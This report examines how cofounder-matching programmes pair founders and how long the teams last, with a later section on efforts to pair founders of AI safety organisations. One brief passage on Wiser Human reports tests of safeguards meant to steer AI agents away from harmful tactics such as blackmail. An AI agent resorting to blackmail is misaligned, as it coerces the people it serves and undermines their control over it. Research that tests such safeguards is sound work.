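### Online introductions at Y Combinator

Staff at Y Combinator check each new profile on its matching service before other users can see it. According to Y Combinator's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user can then send up to 15 invitations a week. When someone accepts, both people get an email and arrange the next steps themselves. Y Combinator recommends an early video call, then a trial project of two to four weeks, with the hours and length agreed in writing. On a podcast, Y Combinator staff also advised pairs to settle beforehand who would own the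 work.

When the service opened to everyone in July 2021, Li counted 9,000 matches among 4,500 founders. Three months later, Li and Bernstein counted 16,000 profiles, 130,000 invitations and 33,000 matches (*What do people want in a co-founder?*, 2021), so users had accepted about a quarter of the invitations. At that rate, someone who sends all 15 invitations allowed each week would get nearly four matches a week. A trial project takes at least two weeks, so that person would get matches much faster than they could test them.

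Y Combinator's current figure is 100,000 matches, but the service had already passed that by January 2023, so the real total is probably much higher. By then it had 40,000 profiles, and more than a dozen teams that met through it had been admitted to Y Combinator's start-up programme, or roughly one team for every 8,000 matches. More teams must have formed, since some will have been rejected or never applied, but Y Combinator didn't say how many. Its staff also said it was too early to know whether the admitted teams would last seven to ten years.

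They reported that 70 percent of meetings happen within two weeks of a match, and concluded that people meet soon or not at all. Because this is a percentage of meetings, it doesn't show how many matches led to one.

One of the successful pairs went through several steps between being matched and becoming cofounders. Angie, who was starting Kiwi Biosciences, thought David was the right partner as soon as they met. David was in the middle of a trial project with someone else from the service and thought her idea would never work, but he agreed to advise her once a week. Later the two answered a list of 50 questions for cofounders and worked together for a month, after which they found it easy to decide to become cofounders. Y Combinator chose this story because it ended well, so we can't infer from it how often a reluctant adviser becomes a cofounder.

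People on the service seem to look for complementary skills. Li and Bernstein found that 68 percent of matches paired a technical founder with a non-technical one. Random matching would have produced about 49 percent, because about 42 percent of users called themselves technical, meaning that they could build a product without outside help. Ruef and colleagues had seen little sign of such a preference among American founders, who mostly chose from people they knew. A large pool and a search form may make the preference easier to act on, at least when users are only deciding whom to talk to.

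Only 31 percent of users could take charge of engineering, while 62 percent wanted a cofounder who could. Engineers had 4.8 matches on average, compared with 3.6 for all users. Alignment research might have a similar imbalance, with many willing managers and few people whose research judgement others trust. If so, an introduction service would help managers compete for those few researchers but wouldn't increase their number.

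Y Combinator's staff argue that complementary skills matter less than whether partners agree on goals, money and working hours, because founders can learn fundraising, marketing and even sales. They make an exception for programming, and tell founders who can't code to find a technical partner or learn to code. This fits the theory that a partner is most useful for a skill that takes a long time to learn.

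Outsiders disagree about how well Y Combinator's matching service works. For *International Co-Founder Matching Analysis*, Raymond (2025) interviewed nine organisations that help build founding teams and concluded that the service had created many long-lasting matches. But one interviewee, an investor in Calgary, said many of its users weren't serious about starting a business. Raymond also found that nobody seemed to measure accurately whether matches last, so the favourable conclusion must rest mainly on impressions.

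### Changing partners within a cohort

Entrepreneurs First brings participants together in one place and pays them while they look for a cofounder. *My Experience at Entrepreneur First* (Castillo, 2023) describes a Berlin cohort of about 50 people that began in autumn 2022. Most had recently left a job or finished a degree, usually a doctorate. Each received €2,000 a month for three months.

Entrepreneurs First participants spent much of the first eight weeks talking in pairs about business ideas. If two people found an idea they both liked, they could form a team and start interviewing customers. Either could leave the team and return to the pool. Anyone without a team after eight weeks had to leave the programme but kept the full stipend. The remaining teams pitched to an investment committee, which decided whether Entrepreneurs First would invest in them. The committee saw a video, slides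 and a product demonstration, and also considered what staff thought of the team.

Castillo tried three teams, and the committee turned down the last one. Participants in Castillo's cohort formed 49 teams, 13 of which presented to the committee. About half the participants had no team at the end of the three months. The count comes from another participant, and Castillo doesn't report how many teams received funding.

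Entrepreneurs First says that 80 percent of participants find a cofounder within eight weeks, although half of the Berlin cohort ended up without one. Its *Start a company with a stranger* (2017) also says that most founders go through about 2.5 teams in that time. If 100 people each joined 2.5 teams, they would form 125 pairs. If 80 of them had a partner in week eight, 40 of those pairs, or 32 percent, would still be together. That is close to the 27 percent of Berlin teams that got as far as the committee.

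So both sources imply that around seven in ten teams end within three months. The two figures for people differ partly because one is for week eight and the other is for the end of the third month, by which time more teams may have split. The Berlin participants also seem to have tried fewer partners, about two each if all the teams were pairs. Entrepreneurs First may be counting people who found a cofounder and then lost them.

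Entrepreneurs First treats early breakups as part of its method. It argues that people who look for a cofounder on their own often stay with a poor one because they have no alternative, while a participant who leaves a partner can start testing another the next day. It tells participants to judge a team by its productivity rather than by deep conversations about values.

Productivity is a sensible test for a software start-up, because a pair can interview 20 customers in a week and find out whether anyone wants the product. It works less well for research, where two people could run ten experiments in a fortnight, enjoy it, and still not know whether they had chosen a question worth asking. A trial for research leads would need to include some work on choosing the question, perhaps with an experienced researcher to assess the result.

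Staff can only advise on pairings if they know how the partners are getting on. Castillo complained that staff graded the weekly check-ins, so teams turned them into pitches and had less reason to raise difficult questions. A pair unsure about working together would presumably have kept quiet about that too. A programme could avoid this by having different people advise pairs and decide on funding.

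Entrepreneurs First has changed its format since the Berlin cohort. Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First scraps France and Germany schemes in favour of US* (2025) reports that the organisation was closing its French cohort, moving its German residency to San Francisco and planning larger cohorts for 2026. Entrepreneurs First's *Program* describes the London version, in which participants spend 12 weeks finding a partner and an idea, and funded teams then spend 12 weeks in San Francisco.

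A cohort of 50 people can form 1,225 pairs and a cohort of 80 can form 3,160, but each person still has time to test only two or three partners. The extra choice in a larger cohort helps only if participants or staff can tell in advance which partners are worth testing.

Entrepreneurs First also now divides its applicants into narrower groups. It has planned a San Francisco residency for young Europeans and a London programme for people with at least seven years' experience who have already helped to start a company. Participants may like being among their peers, but a young researcher on one programme is less likely to meet an experienced manager on the other. Combining research judgement with management experience would probably require mixing the two groups.

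### How Antler forms pairs

Antler's residency works in a similar way. According to Antler's *The best way to launch your startup*, the American version that began in October 2024 lasted eight weeks and had 80 founders in each batch, with a pitch to the investment committee in the final week. It admitted both individuals and existing teams.

The organisers also have participants work together. *Founder chemistry* (Li, 2020; a different Li from Y Combinator's), a participant's account of a programme in Sydney, describes four "design sprints" in the first week. In each one, an assigned group developed an idea and presented it to the cohort. Li led some groups and followed in others, and she looked out for people who noticed when a teammate hadn't had a chance to speak. Such exercises give everyone a first impression of several people at once without anyone having to turn someone down.

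Raymond interviewed a director of Antler Canada, who said that staff assess applicants without considering the quality of their ideas and choose each cohort for its mix of people. They look above all for equal commitment within pairs. They want partners to discuss values, family and the division of shares very early, using a published list of 50 questions, and they discourage people from committing to one partner before meeting the others.

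After a late breakup, most of the other good partners may already have teams, so Antler's *How to make the most of your residency* tells founders to keep an up-to-date shortlist of alternatives. This is practical advice, but a partner who finds out about the shortlist may be slower to commit.

In City AM's *Antler bets on the UK's next generation of founders*, one of Antler's London partners said that people very rarely end up building the idea they arrived with. Two participants who pair up only because they like the same proposal may have little in common a month later. The same could happen to a pair of alignment researchers whose first experiments fail.

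Antler Canada receives about 10,000 applications a year, meets about 1,200 of the applicants and admits 60 to 80 people to each of its two cohorts. In its latest cohort at the time of the interview, 85 percent of participants found a match. Of the roughly 30 companies in its portfolio, 22 or 23 had founders who met through the residency. The others had found a partner elsewhere or arrived as a team.

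If 85 percent of a cohort that size found partners, they would have formed 25 to 34 pairs, which is about the number of companies in Antler Canada's entire portfolio. Evidently, many matches don't become companies that Antler funds. Antler does not appear to have published how often its pairs break up or how many of its companies survive.

### Rotating partners before anyone commits

At Antler and Entrepreneurs First, participants choose whom to work with for most of the programme. Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator run by the non-profit Ambitious Impact, has its participants work with a series of partners before they settle on one.

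Charity Entrepreneurship's *How It Works* describes an eight-week programme. During the first five weeks, three online and two in London, participants work on tasks that charity founders face, such as drafting a budget, planning how to measure results and writing an agreement between founders. They learn which people they work well with and which of the incubator's researched ideas they would like to pursue. Senior staff then advise on the final pairings. Each pair has three weeks to write a proposal, which a network of funders considers over the next two weeks.

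Charity Entrepreneurship's projects make it easier to compare partners because they end whether or not they went well, so both people can move on without a rejection. At Entrepreneurs First, a participant has to leave one partner to test another, and may hesitate if the alternatives look worse. But partners have little at stake in a short exercise, and someone who is pleasant to work with while drafting an imaginary budget may be much less pleasant when there isn't enough money to pay both salaries.

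Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to Successfully Pick a Co-Founder* usually recommends two founders, because a third salary is hard to fund and two of the three may routinely outvote the third. It recommends that partners share values, plan to stay for a similar length of time, and bring different skills, such as research and communications. Someone who expects to run a charity for five to ten years is a poor match for someone who wants to try it for two. The paper advises founders who can't find the right person to start alone and add someone later.

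Founders can depart from the initial guidance. Samantha Kagel, the head of Ambitious Impact, says in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that about a quarter of new organisations do so, in some cases by launching with three founders.

Rotation might also show people their own weaknesses. *Why Experienced Founders Should Still Consider Incubators*, an essay by someone who helped to create an incubator, compares rotation to a dance class in which changing partners reveals mistakes that a regular partner had been covering up. A researcher who always works with a well-organised colleague may not realise how badly they plan until they work with somebody else. This is one of the few ways matching could develop a person's ability even if the match fails. But it is an argument from analogy, and none of these programmes has published a test of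 participants' skills before and after.

Ambitious Impact is now changing both the pairing and the ideas. It expects to match specialists with generalists, but calls this a hypothesis and may let some specialists found alone or in pairs. Pairing a specialist with a generalist is similar to pairing a researcher with a manager, so the results would be useful to anyone planning a programme for research leads.

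In Ambitious Impact's round starting in February 2027, founders will receive a broad problem instead of a narrowly specified idea. After the eight-week programme, they will have a funded three-month exploration phase before they pitch for money. This will test the partnership for much longer than the three weeks in the older format, and the partners will have to decide together what to do. The new format also gives founders some choice of idea. In the Hamburg experiment, teams of strangers produced better proposals when they could choose their own idea.

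### How long the teams last

About a quarter of the organisations that come out of Charity Entrepreneurship close within two years. Coefficient Giving quotes Kagel as saying that this share could be higher, because closing a weak organisation frees its staff and money for something better.

Some closures have little to do with the founders. The Maternal Health Initiative shut down after its own data suggested that the evidence behind the idea was much weaker than it had seemed. Kagel calls this an idea failure, as opposed to an execution failure, in which the team carries out a sound idea badly. Cofounders who break up or work together poorly are a common example of execution failure. She does not say how many closures had this cause.

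A charity can close while its founders are still on good terms, and it can stay open after one of them leaves. The closure rate therefore doesn't measure how often founders split up, and it would be wrong to compare it with Walker's similar figure of 25.6 percent for start-ups that had lost a founder by year four.

Ambitious Impact has responded by trying to bring out conflict earlier, during the programme. Staff want to see how constructively each pair resolves disagreements, and want unsuitable pairs to split quickly. The approach makes sense in theory, but Kagel gives no figures on whether it has reduced later breakups.

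Matt Clifford, who cofounded Entrepreneurs First, blames teams less often. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, he says that very few of its portfolio companies failed because of poor execution, and that most failed because customers didn't want the product. But most of the weaker pairs never enter the portfolio, because they split up or fail to convince the committee first. Charity Entrepreneurship also researches its ideas beforehand, so team problems may make up a larger share of its risks. An alignment group would face both risks, since its founders might fall out and its research idea might be wrong.

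Entrepreneurs First had created 626 companies by June 2022, and 450 of them were still going (Lewin, 2022, *Stripe founders back Entrepreneur First in latest $158m round of funding*). That is a survival rate of 72 percent, but many of the companies were young. Clifford said it created about 120 a year. If all of the roughly 240 companies from the previous two years had survived, only 54 percent of the older ones would still have been open. We can't tell from either percentage whether both founders were still at the surviving companies.

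Even the number of companies Entrepreneurs First has created is uncertain. In 2025, Sifted reported that the programme had paired around 500 founding teams since 2011, fewer than the 626 companies it was said to have created by 2022. The 2025 figure may leave out companies that closed or whose founders already knew each other, but Sifted doesn't explain the difference.

One smaller programme collects better records. Raymond describes a Columbia University programme that finds business partners for climate-technology start-ups from a pool of more than 150 vetted professionals. A candidate works with the start-up for a paid trial of three to four months, at $100 an hour for up to 120 hours. After a match, the start-up has to report on its progress for three years.

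The scheme had made 15 successful matches in three years, and another 15 trials were under way in 2024. Its budget is 5 million over five years, presumably in dollars, which works out to about $200,000 per successful match. That is expensive for an introduction, but it may be worth it if a good match gives a research group a leader it would otherwise lack. The long trial is also consistent with Raymond's general finding that people often need three to six months to find and test the right cofounder, which is longer than the two months or so that most cohorts allow.

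Conception X, a British programme for doctoral researchers that Raymond also studied, makes little effort to match cofounders. A manager's impression is that its most successful teams are usually two or three researchers who already work together, often in the same laboratory. This agrees with the evidence in favour of founding with former colleagues.

### What the percentages are out of

The programmes' headline figures describe different stages, and several of them use people as the denominator where others use teams or companies.

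| Programme | Source | Count | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator's service, 2021 | Li and Bernstein | Accepted invitations | Invitations sent | 25% |
| Entrepreneurs First | Entrepreneurs First | People who find a cofounder within eight weeks | Participants | 80% |
| Entrepreneurs First, one Berlin cohort | Castillo | Teams that pitched for investment | Teams formed | 27% |
| Entrepreneurs First, 2022 | Lewin | Companies still going | Companies created | 72% |
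| Antler Canada, one cohort | Raymond | People who found a match | Participants | 85% |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | Coefficient Giving | Organisations closed within two years | Organisations launched | About 25% |

Charity Entrepreneurship says that about 95 percent of the projects from its programme get seed funding, while Coefficient Giving says that about 85 percent of the programme's participants do. Both figures could be true of the same cohort because they have different denominators. If one participant in ten ended up without a project and 95 percent of the projects got funding, about 85 percent of participants would be funded. The lower figure is also more recent, so funding may have become harder to get.

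High percentages at each stage can still leave few people in lasting teams. Suppose 100 people join a programme and 80 have a cofounder in week eight. When the committee meets, 52 are still in pairs, roughly as in Berlin, so 26 teams pitch. If the committee funds half of them (an invented figure), there are 13 companies. If 72 percent of those are still open a few years later, about nine remain, with 18 of the original 100 people if no founder has left.

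That could still be a good result. If the 100 participants spent an average of two and a half months on the programme, it took about 21 years of their combined time, or a little over two years for each surviving company. Training one research lead through a doctorate takes longer. But the comparison is fair only if the companies would not have existed without the programme and their founders can lead.

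### What the founders would have done anyway

Clifford says that Entrepreneurs First exists to create companies that would not otherwise exist. Some founders agree, including John Flynn, a cofounder of the speech company Sonantic. He told Entrepreneurs First that Sonantic would not have existed without the programme, because he would never have met his cofounder, Zeena. He is probably right about Sonantic, but he might still have started another company with somebody else.

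Ambitious Impact has published a rare estimate of how often that happens. Its Founding to Give programme helped people start businesses and required them to pledge that half of what they earned from selling the company would go to effective charities. In its launch announcement, Ambitious Impact promised each participant a cofounder with similar values and complementary skills. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* reports that the programme ran two cohorts, received over 3,000 applications, selected 38 founders and launched 24 start-ups. Ambitious Impact has since closed the programme to concentrate on non-profits.

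The number of start-ups launched overstates how many matches the programme made, because not all of those start-ups can have been founded by pairs formed on the programme. If no founder started more than one company, 38 people could have filled at most 14 two-person teams, leaving ten start-ups with a single participant. Some of those ten may have had a cofounder from outside the programme.

Ambitious Impact thinks that cofounders would have been easier to match if each programme had stuck to one industry. Suppose a cohort has ten researchers and ten managers, which makes 100 possible researcher-manager pairs. If their interests are spread evenly over five topics, only about 20 of those pairs share a topic. If one in five of those 20 is compatible, the cohort has four good pairs, and some of them may involve the same person. A programme for alignment researchers would have the advantage of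 a single field, but its participants might still disagree about which problems in that field matter.

Before the programme began, the median founder thought they had a 65 to 75 percent chance of founding something within three years without it. If that were also the average, about 25 to 29 of the 38 would have become founders anyway, and the programme would have added 9 to 13. At a direct cost of about £260,000 per cohort, each additional founder would have cost £40,000 to £58,000.

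These numbers are rough because people may be too optimistic about their own plans. Ambitious Impact notes that fewer participants had taken a practical step such as leaving their job, so the programme may have made more difference than the survey suggests. It could also have helped those who would have founded something anyway to start sooner or with a better partner, which the survey question didn't measure. Even so, the estimate shows that the number of teams a programme forms is a poor measure of what it adds, because the people most likely to apply have often already decided to found something.

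For a programme that trains research leads, the equivalent question would be whether participants expected to be leading a group within three years without it. Organisers should also ask what participants would give up, because an able researcher who leaves a good team to found a mediocre one could be a loss to the field, even though the programme would count the new group as a success.

The poor results of participants who find no partner are weak evidence that a cofounder would have helped them, even though they passed the same selection as those who found one. The founders of Entrepreneurs First write on its advice site that, of the thousands of people they have worked with, they can count the successful solo founders on one hand. But they also say that participants who stay alone can almost never persuade the investment panel to fund them. Those participants usually lack funding as well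 as a partner, and many of them may be alone because nobody in the cohort wanted to work with them.

Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group. Antler Canada meets about 1,200 people a year and admits fewer than 160, so it must turn away many who only just missed a place. It could ask them two years later whether they had founded a company, with whom, and whether it was still operating. A programme with more good applicants than places could also choose among the borderline ones by lottery, which would largely avoid selection effects.

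Antler could also compare teams of strangers with teams that arrived together, since both go through the same residency and face the same committee. This would remove one weakness of the Kickstarter and technology-company data, in which strangers had no organiser to help them. Some selection effects would remain, because a pair that applies together has already stayed together for some time. But if Antler counted departures over the same number of years in both groups, it would have the first direct figures on whether strangers who tested each other in a residency stay together as long as people who already knew each other.

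## Attempts to pair founders of AI safety organisations

The two best-documented attempts to pair founders in AI safety are a process that six people ran for themselves in 2022 and an incubator's pilot in the winter of 2024/25. Both were too small to give a reliable success rate, but they show how particular partnerships began and ended.

### Six candidates for one company

In April 2022, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes was looking for people to start a company that would supply better human data for alignment research. Researchers use human data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, to train and test models. Barnes spoke to several interested people at a conference in London and sent them a five-page description of the idea. Six people took it further and spent seven weeks deciding who should found the company, according to Patrick Gruban (2022), who was one of them. They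 ran the process themselves, with advice from Charity Entrepreneurship.

The six participants began with a published list of 50 questions for potential cofounders, which they edited together. Everyone wrote answers, shared them, and then discussed them in a one-to-one call with each of the others. None of the 15 possible pairs ruled out founding together. The calls may have helped people get to know each other, but since every pair passed, the process couldn't identify the best one.

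For the next five weeks, each person worked with a different partner each week for 45 minutes. Nobody had prepared tasks, so in the first and third weeks each pair invented an assignment, which another pair attempted the following week. They used the fifth week to plan a weekend together. By then everyone had worked with everyone else, but each pair had spent only 45 minutes working together, compared with the two to four weeks Y Combinator recommends for a trial project. One participant said it was surprisingly hard to invent useful tests, because so much of a founder's work involves pursuing a complicated goal without instructions.

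The group then met in London for two days. In the first session, two of the six said they weren't currently considering becoming cofounders but would be glad to advise. A third wanted to pursue a related idea instead and hoped to persuade the others to join. Nine of the 15 pairs included at least one of the two who had withdrawn, so more than half of the calls and paired sessions had tested partnerships that were not going to happen. Asking about commitment earlier might have saved much of that time, unless the two decided only during the process.

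On the second morning, everyone present wrote down whom they would most like to found with. They pasted their answers into a shared document at the same moment, so nobody could adjust theirs after seeing someone else's. One participant's flight had been delayed, so the group repeated the exercise that afternoon with all six present. Three people still wanted to be cofounders, and two of them had chosen the same person. After more one-to-one conversations, he picked one of the two, mainly because he and that person had worked together before.

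After seven weeks of organised matching, the two people who paired up were former coworkers. The choice was reasonable, since teams of former coworkers tend to do well. But it also suggests that the questions and short tasks taught them less about each other than working together already had. A candidate who had never worked with any of the others would have been at a disadvantage, which the process did little to remove.

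All six rated the result as good but thought less of the process. On a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness, they gave the one-to-one conversations in London an average of 4.3 and the final narrowing down 4.4. The earlier steps averaged from 2.3, for the 50 questions, to 3.8, though four of the six found the weekly online sessions useful. The conversations in London may have gone well partly because people had already spent weeks getting to know each other.

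The chosen pair, Rudolf Laine and Mathieu Putz, spent about six weeks on the idea, mostly interviewing alignment researchers who were potential customers, and then decided not to go ahead. Siméon Campos, another of the six, concluded that the group should have done such interviews before choosing founders, because most members had only a vague picture of the company. Maris Sala would have replaced the short sessions with specific projects lasting a few weeks. If several pairs had each interviewed a few researchers, they could have tested the idea and their partnerships at the same time.

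Gruban doesn't describe a falling-out, so the attempt seems to have failed because of the idea rather than the match. It took only six weeks and avoided creating a weak company, but it did not lead to an organisation. It could have produced at most one pair of founders from six willing people, because there was only one idea to pair them around.

### Catalyze Impact's plan

Catalyze Impact is a non-profit that helps people start AI safety organisations. In a 2023 funding proposal, it argued that the field had too few research jobs, so many able researchers worked alone or took jobs outside AI safety. It said existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to employ these researchers, and new organisations would create more jobs.

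The proposed programme would bring up to 20 people together for three months. About half would be researchers or engineers, ideally with a research direction that a panel of experts found promising. The rest would be entrepreneurial generalists with roughly two or more years of experience managing projects. Participants would attend workshops on subjects such as hiring and research management, and try out possible cofounders by doing assignments together.

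This is close to the idea that a researcher and a manager could split a research lead's job. But Catalyze also wanted its researchers to already have an aptitude for managing research when they applied, so some of the people it hoped to attract might have become research leads without a partner.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS and an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, made a small grant towards the plan. Kidd had seen many MATS participants who wanted to found organisations but had no entrepreneurial experience and few suitable cofounders in their networks. But he worried that there might not be enough high-level research talent to produce many viable organisations straight away, which would leave many of the generalists with nobody suitable to pair with.

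Catalyze aimed for at least 60 percent of participants to find a cofounder through the programme and still be working with them four months after it ended. It also aimed for at least 30 percent of the new organisations to each raise more than $1 million within a year, and hoped for at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years.

The budget for this version was $635,000. By mid-2024, Catalyze had raised about $130,000 and was planning an adjusted programme. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* describes an online phase in November and December, followed by one in London in January. During the online phase, participants would test potential cofounders through joint projects. Towards the end, they would decide whether to continue with the cofounder they had found, and staff would assess whether the pair was ready for London.

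The original plan had been one month online and two in person, so the new design roughly reversed that. Catalyze had warned in its proposal that more time online would make it harder to judge whether cofounders suited each other. The 2022 group's ratings also suggest this.

### Results of the pilot

More than 200 people applied, according to Catalyze Impact, and eleven organisations took part. Catalyze Impact introduced them in an overview that also named their founders:

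| Founders listed | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | Lyra Research, an unnamed project led by Jacques Thibodeau, TamperSec, More Light, Luthien, Live Theory, Anchor Research |
| Two | 3 | Wiser Human, Aintelope, AI Leadership Collective |
| Three | 1 | Netholabs |

Seven of the eleven organisations from Catalyze's programme listed only one founder, even though the programme was designed around finding a cofounder. Catalyze must have let some people continue alone, or some pairs must have split before the overview came out. Lists of founders can also leave out people who contribute a lot. Live Theory, for example, listed one founder but was seeking funding for the equivalent of about four full-time researchers and developers who were already giving it much of their time.

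Catalyze does not appear to have published a result against its target of three in five, but its overview allows a rough estimate. It lists 16 founders, nine of them in teams of two or three. If all nine met their partners through the programme and were still working with them four months later, the share would be 56 percent, just short of the target. Including Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, the founder of Lyra Research, who teamed up later, would raise it to 69 percent. But only their partnership clearly came from the programme, and the two of them make up 13 percent of the founders listed. The share of all participants could be lower still, because some people may have taken part in the online phase and left without an organisation.

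In surveys published by Catalyze, 66 percent of participants said at the end of the online phase that their time on it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. At the end of the London phase, the figure was 85 percent. The programme's design may explain part of the increase, since people who had found neither a partner nor a promising idea were less likely to reach London and answer the second survey.

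Participants also estimated that the programme had brought their founding plans forward by about 11 months on average, which would be a large benefit from three months' work. But participants who said the programme accelerated their plans must have expected to carry them out eventually. For them, it changed when they founded and perhaps how well, so the field gained some months of work rather than an additional founder. Others said that the programme had made their organisation possible.

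The pilot did not start at least one of the organisations, TamperSec. Its founder, Jonathan Happel, had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the online phase began. Catalyze's early statement that eleven organisations "participated" is therefore more accurate than its later statement that the pilot "incubated" eleven.

Catalyze reported that Luthien had initially raised nearly $190,000 through its network of funders, Mehta and Thibodeau's organisation $110,000, and Wiser Human $15,000. Luthien had a solo founder, so these funders were willing to back at least one person without a partner, but three organisations are far too few to compare solo founders with teams.

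### The partnership behind Coordinal Research

Mehta and Thibodeau, who founded an organisation together, are the clearest reported match from the pilot. Mehta had a doctorate in machine learning and had worked at a start-up. Thibodeau had been a data scientist before becoming an independent alignment researcher. Both had been through the MATS programme and arrived at similar projects, which used AI agents to automate parts of alignment research.

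Mehta first worked with someone else from the programme. That partnership ended in late January 2025, and Mehta then began working with Thibodeau. In its funding pitch that year, Coordinal Research said that it was formerly Lyra Research, that it was merging with Vectis AI, and that its team had formed during the Catalyze programme. Mehta told Catalyze that cofounder matching had contributed directly and that it was impossible to imagine Coordinal existing without the programme.

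That is probably true of Coordinal, but both founders already had a project of their own, so the match merged two small organisations and did not give the field an additional one. The merger may have been sensible, because two groups building nearly the same tool would have competed for the same users and funders.

Thibodeau and Mehta were both technical, rather than a researcher paired with a manager. Thibodeau acted roughly as chief executive and Mehta as chief technology officer. They spent much of the first half of 2025 applying unsuccessfully for grants. Then an investor who had turned them down during the Catalyze programme agreed to give them seed money. They set up a company and each owned half of it.

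By August they were building separate products. Thibodeau worked on tools to make researchers faster, while Mehta worked on a system that could carry out a whole research project. They split in October 2025, about eight months after the pilot ended. They would have counted as a success under Catalyze's target, because they were still working together at four months. A four-month check excludes pairs that split up as soon as the programme stops supporting them, but it is too early to show whether a research group will last as long as a typical grant.

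In November, Mehta started working with a third partner, found outside the programme, and that partnership ended in late January 2026. Of the three breakups, the earliest did the least harm, as theory predicts. It happened during the programme, and Mehta had a new partner almost at once. In the second, the founders had to unwind a company they owned equally, which they did amicably but slowly. The third was simpler but still involved agreements about intellectual property and fair pay.

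Mehta then tried to finish the work alone. The research system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, roughly tripled in a month. The product for other researchers did less well, and a friend who tried it in February could not work out how to use it. In April the funder Coefficient Giving declined to support a $1 million budget for the following year, citing a lack of research experience. Mehta wound the organisation down and took on contract work.

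Mehta now thinks the second and third breakups were right and should have come sooner, or that founding alone from the start might have been better. Mehta also thinks the advice to find a cofounder partly protects funders. But Mehta describes having tried to do three jobs at once: building an organisation, engineering research and running cloud computing. Mehta seems to have needed help, though perhaps more from two employees than from an equal partner, an option Coordinal never had the money to test.

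A partner with more research experience might have made the last application stronger. That is only a guess, since the funder had other applicants to consider and Coordinal's tools faced competition from the large AI companies. Those companies' products soon included several of the features Mehta had built.

Mehta learned a lot in those 18 months, including how to run reliable tests of AI agents, put a complicated application online and handle the legal side of a company. Mehta seems to have learned most of this by doing the work, often alone. There is little sign that either partner taught the other a skill, and Coordinal never grew into a group where Mehta could practise supervising researchers.

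### Wiser Human and its founders

Wiser Human has lasted longer. It tests ways to keep AI agents under control. Its founders, Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek, both came from digital risk management. According to its *Expression of Interest*, they founded it at the Catalyze incubator in January 2025. In *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems*, Gomez also credits the incubator with the founding.

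Neither statement shows that they met there. The London phase began in January, so they could have been matched online in the previous two months. They could equally have known each other through their profession and applied together. Their similar backgrounds make it plausible that they already knew each other, but people from the same profession also tend to find each other quickly among strangers.

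Wiser Human's first project adapted methods that companies use against dishonest employees and tested whether they could steer AI agents away from harmful tactics such as blackmail. One safeguard was an approved way for an agent to raise the alarm when its task conflicted with a rule. The organisation had received $15,000 from Catalyze's funders and spent its whole grant on computing. It ran 60,000 tests, published a paper in 2025 and planned more experiments.

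It is also an example of what complementary skills might mean in this field. Ben M'Barek had experience in software engineering, product management and risk, while Gomez had a background in AI. Together they had knowledge that many alignment researchers lack, and they applied it to a question where it was relevant. Most of the benefit may have come from combining their field with AI safety rather than from the differences between them.

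### Later cohorts, def/acc and AI Safety Camp

In September 2025, Catalyze was hiring staff to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in AI safety. In 2023 it had stressed the lack of jobs for researchers, but by now it said that too few talented founders were building organisations. Zurek's review of the field's hiring found that the claim about founders is harder to support. Any teams that form in 2026 will need at least another year before their breakup rate can be compared with Walker's figures for start-ups.

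Entrepreneurs First runs a programme called def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, for founders who want to build protective technology. It covers far more than alignment, and its companies could make anything from medical software to weapons. Even a complete record of its teams would therefore provide little evidence about research leads unless it identified the companies that do safety research. Entrepreneurs First's overall survival rate from 2022 can't be used to measure def/acc's results, because the programme did not exist then.

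Both Catalyze and def/acc supported TamperSec, which is developing a secure box for AI hardware that deletes a secret key when it detects physical tampering. The overview lists Happel alone. He had ten years' experience in product development and knew hardware security, so he may not have needed a cofounder much. If both programmes count TamperSec among their results, adding their totals will count it twice.

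AI Safety Camp forms teams for research projects instead of organisations. In its recent format, someone proposes a project and acts as its research lead, other people apply to join, and the lead chooses among them. The team then works together for about three months, mostly online and part-time. The camp resembles a matching programme in that many team members are strangers to each other.

But each project has a lead before it has a team, so the camp can't fill a missing lead's role by combining two people who each have half the skills. It can, however, let someone with little experience of leading try it on a small project, with volunteers who know the arrangement is temporary. If the lead plans badly or picks a dull question, the volunteers lose some evenings and weekends, whereas the staff of a new organisation could lose their jobs.

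It would also be unfair to judge the camp by how many teams stay together, because most are supposed to stop when the project does. A better measure would be how many first-time leads go on to supervise other researchers, compared with applicants whose projects the organisers narrowly turned down. A lead who did well could also invite the best team member to found something later. By then the two would have worked together for three months, compared with the 45 minutes each pair had in 2022.

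### Founders who become research leads

Founding an AI safety organisation doesn't necessarily involve leading research. Two of the eleven organisations in the Catalyze pilot had aims other than research. More Light protects people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, and AI Leadership Collective planned fellowships to help employees of those companies introduce safety measures. Luthien and TamperSec were mainly trying to turn existing research ideas into products, which takes technical leadership but perhaps less judgement about which research questions to ask.

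Gomez is the clearest case of a participant who went on to lead research in another organisation. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Schwab, Gomez et al., 2026) lists her as research team lead for a project at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. The five-author project examined which AI incidents should lead governments to coordinate across borders. Gomez was therefore responsible for other people's research, though on policy rather than technical alignment.

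Catalyze may have helped Gomez reach that position, as may her partnership with Ben M'Barek. But before joining Catalyze she had worked for many years in risk management, which is close to incident response. Crediting Catalyze or the partnership with producing a research lead would require knowing whether she could have led a similar project in 2024.

Jai Dhyani, who founded Luthien, gives the strongest account of learning from the programme. He was an experienced machine learning engineer who says he began with no idea how to build a company or a non-profit and finished confident that he could start one. Within three months of finishing, he had funding for more than a year. He credits the programme's structure, information and connections, and no cofounder appears in the listing. If his account is typical, the teaching and introductions to funders may have helped participants more than the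 matching did. A cheaper programme could offer both without asking anyone to find a partner.

Cecilia Callas, one of the two founders of AI Leadership Collective, told Catalyze that the programme had transformed her career and that she and her cofounder had found seed funding within a few months. Esalen's *Cecilia Callas* now describes her as working at Anthropic, where she helps to explain the importance of AI safety. A programme that counted only organisations might record her move as a loss, although she may be doing as much good in her new job. Either way, her move would not add to the number of research leads.

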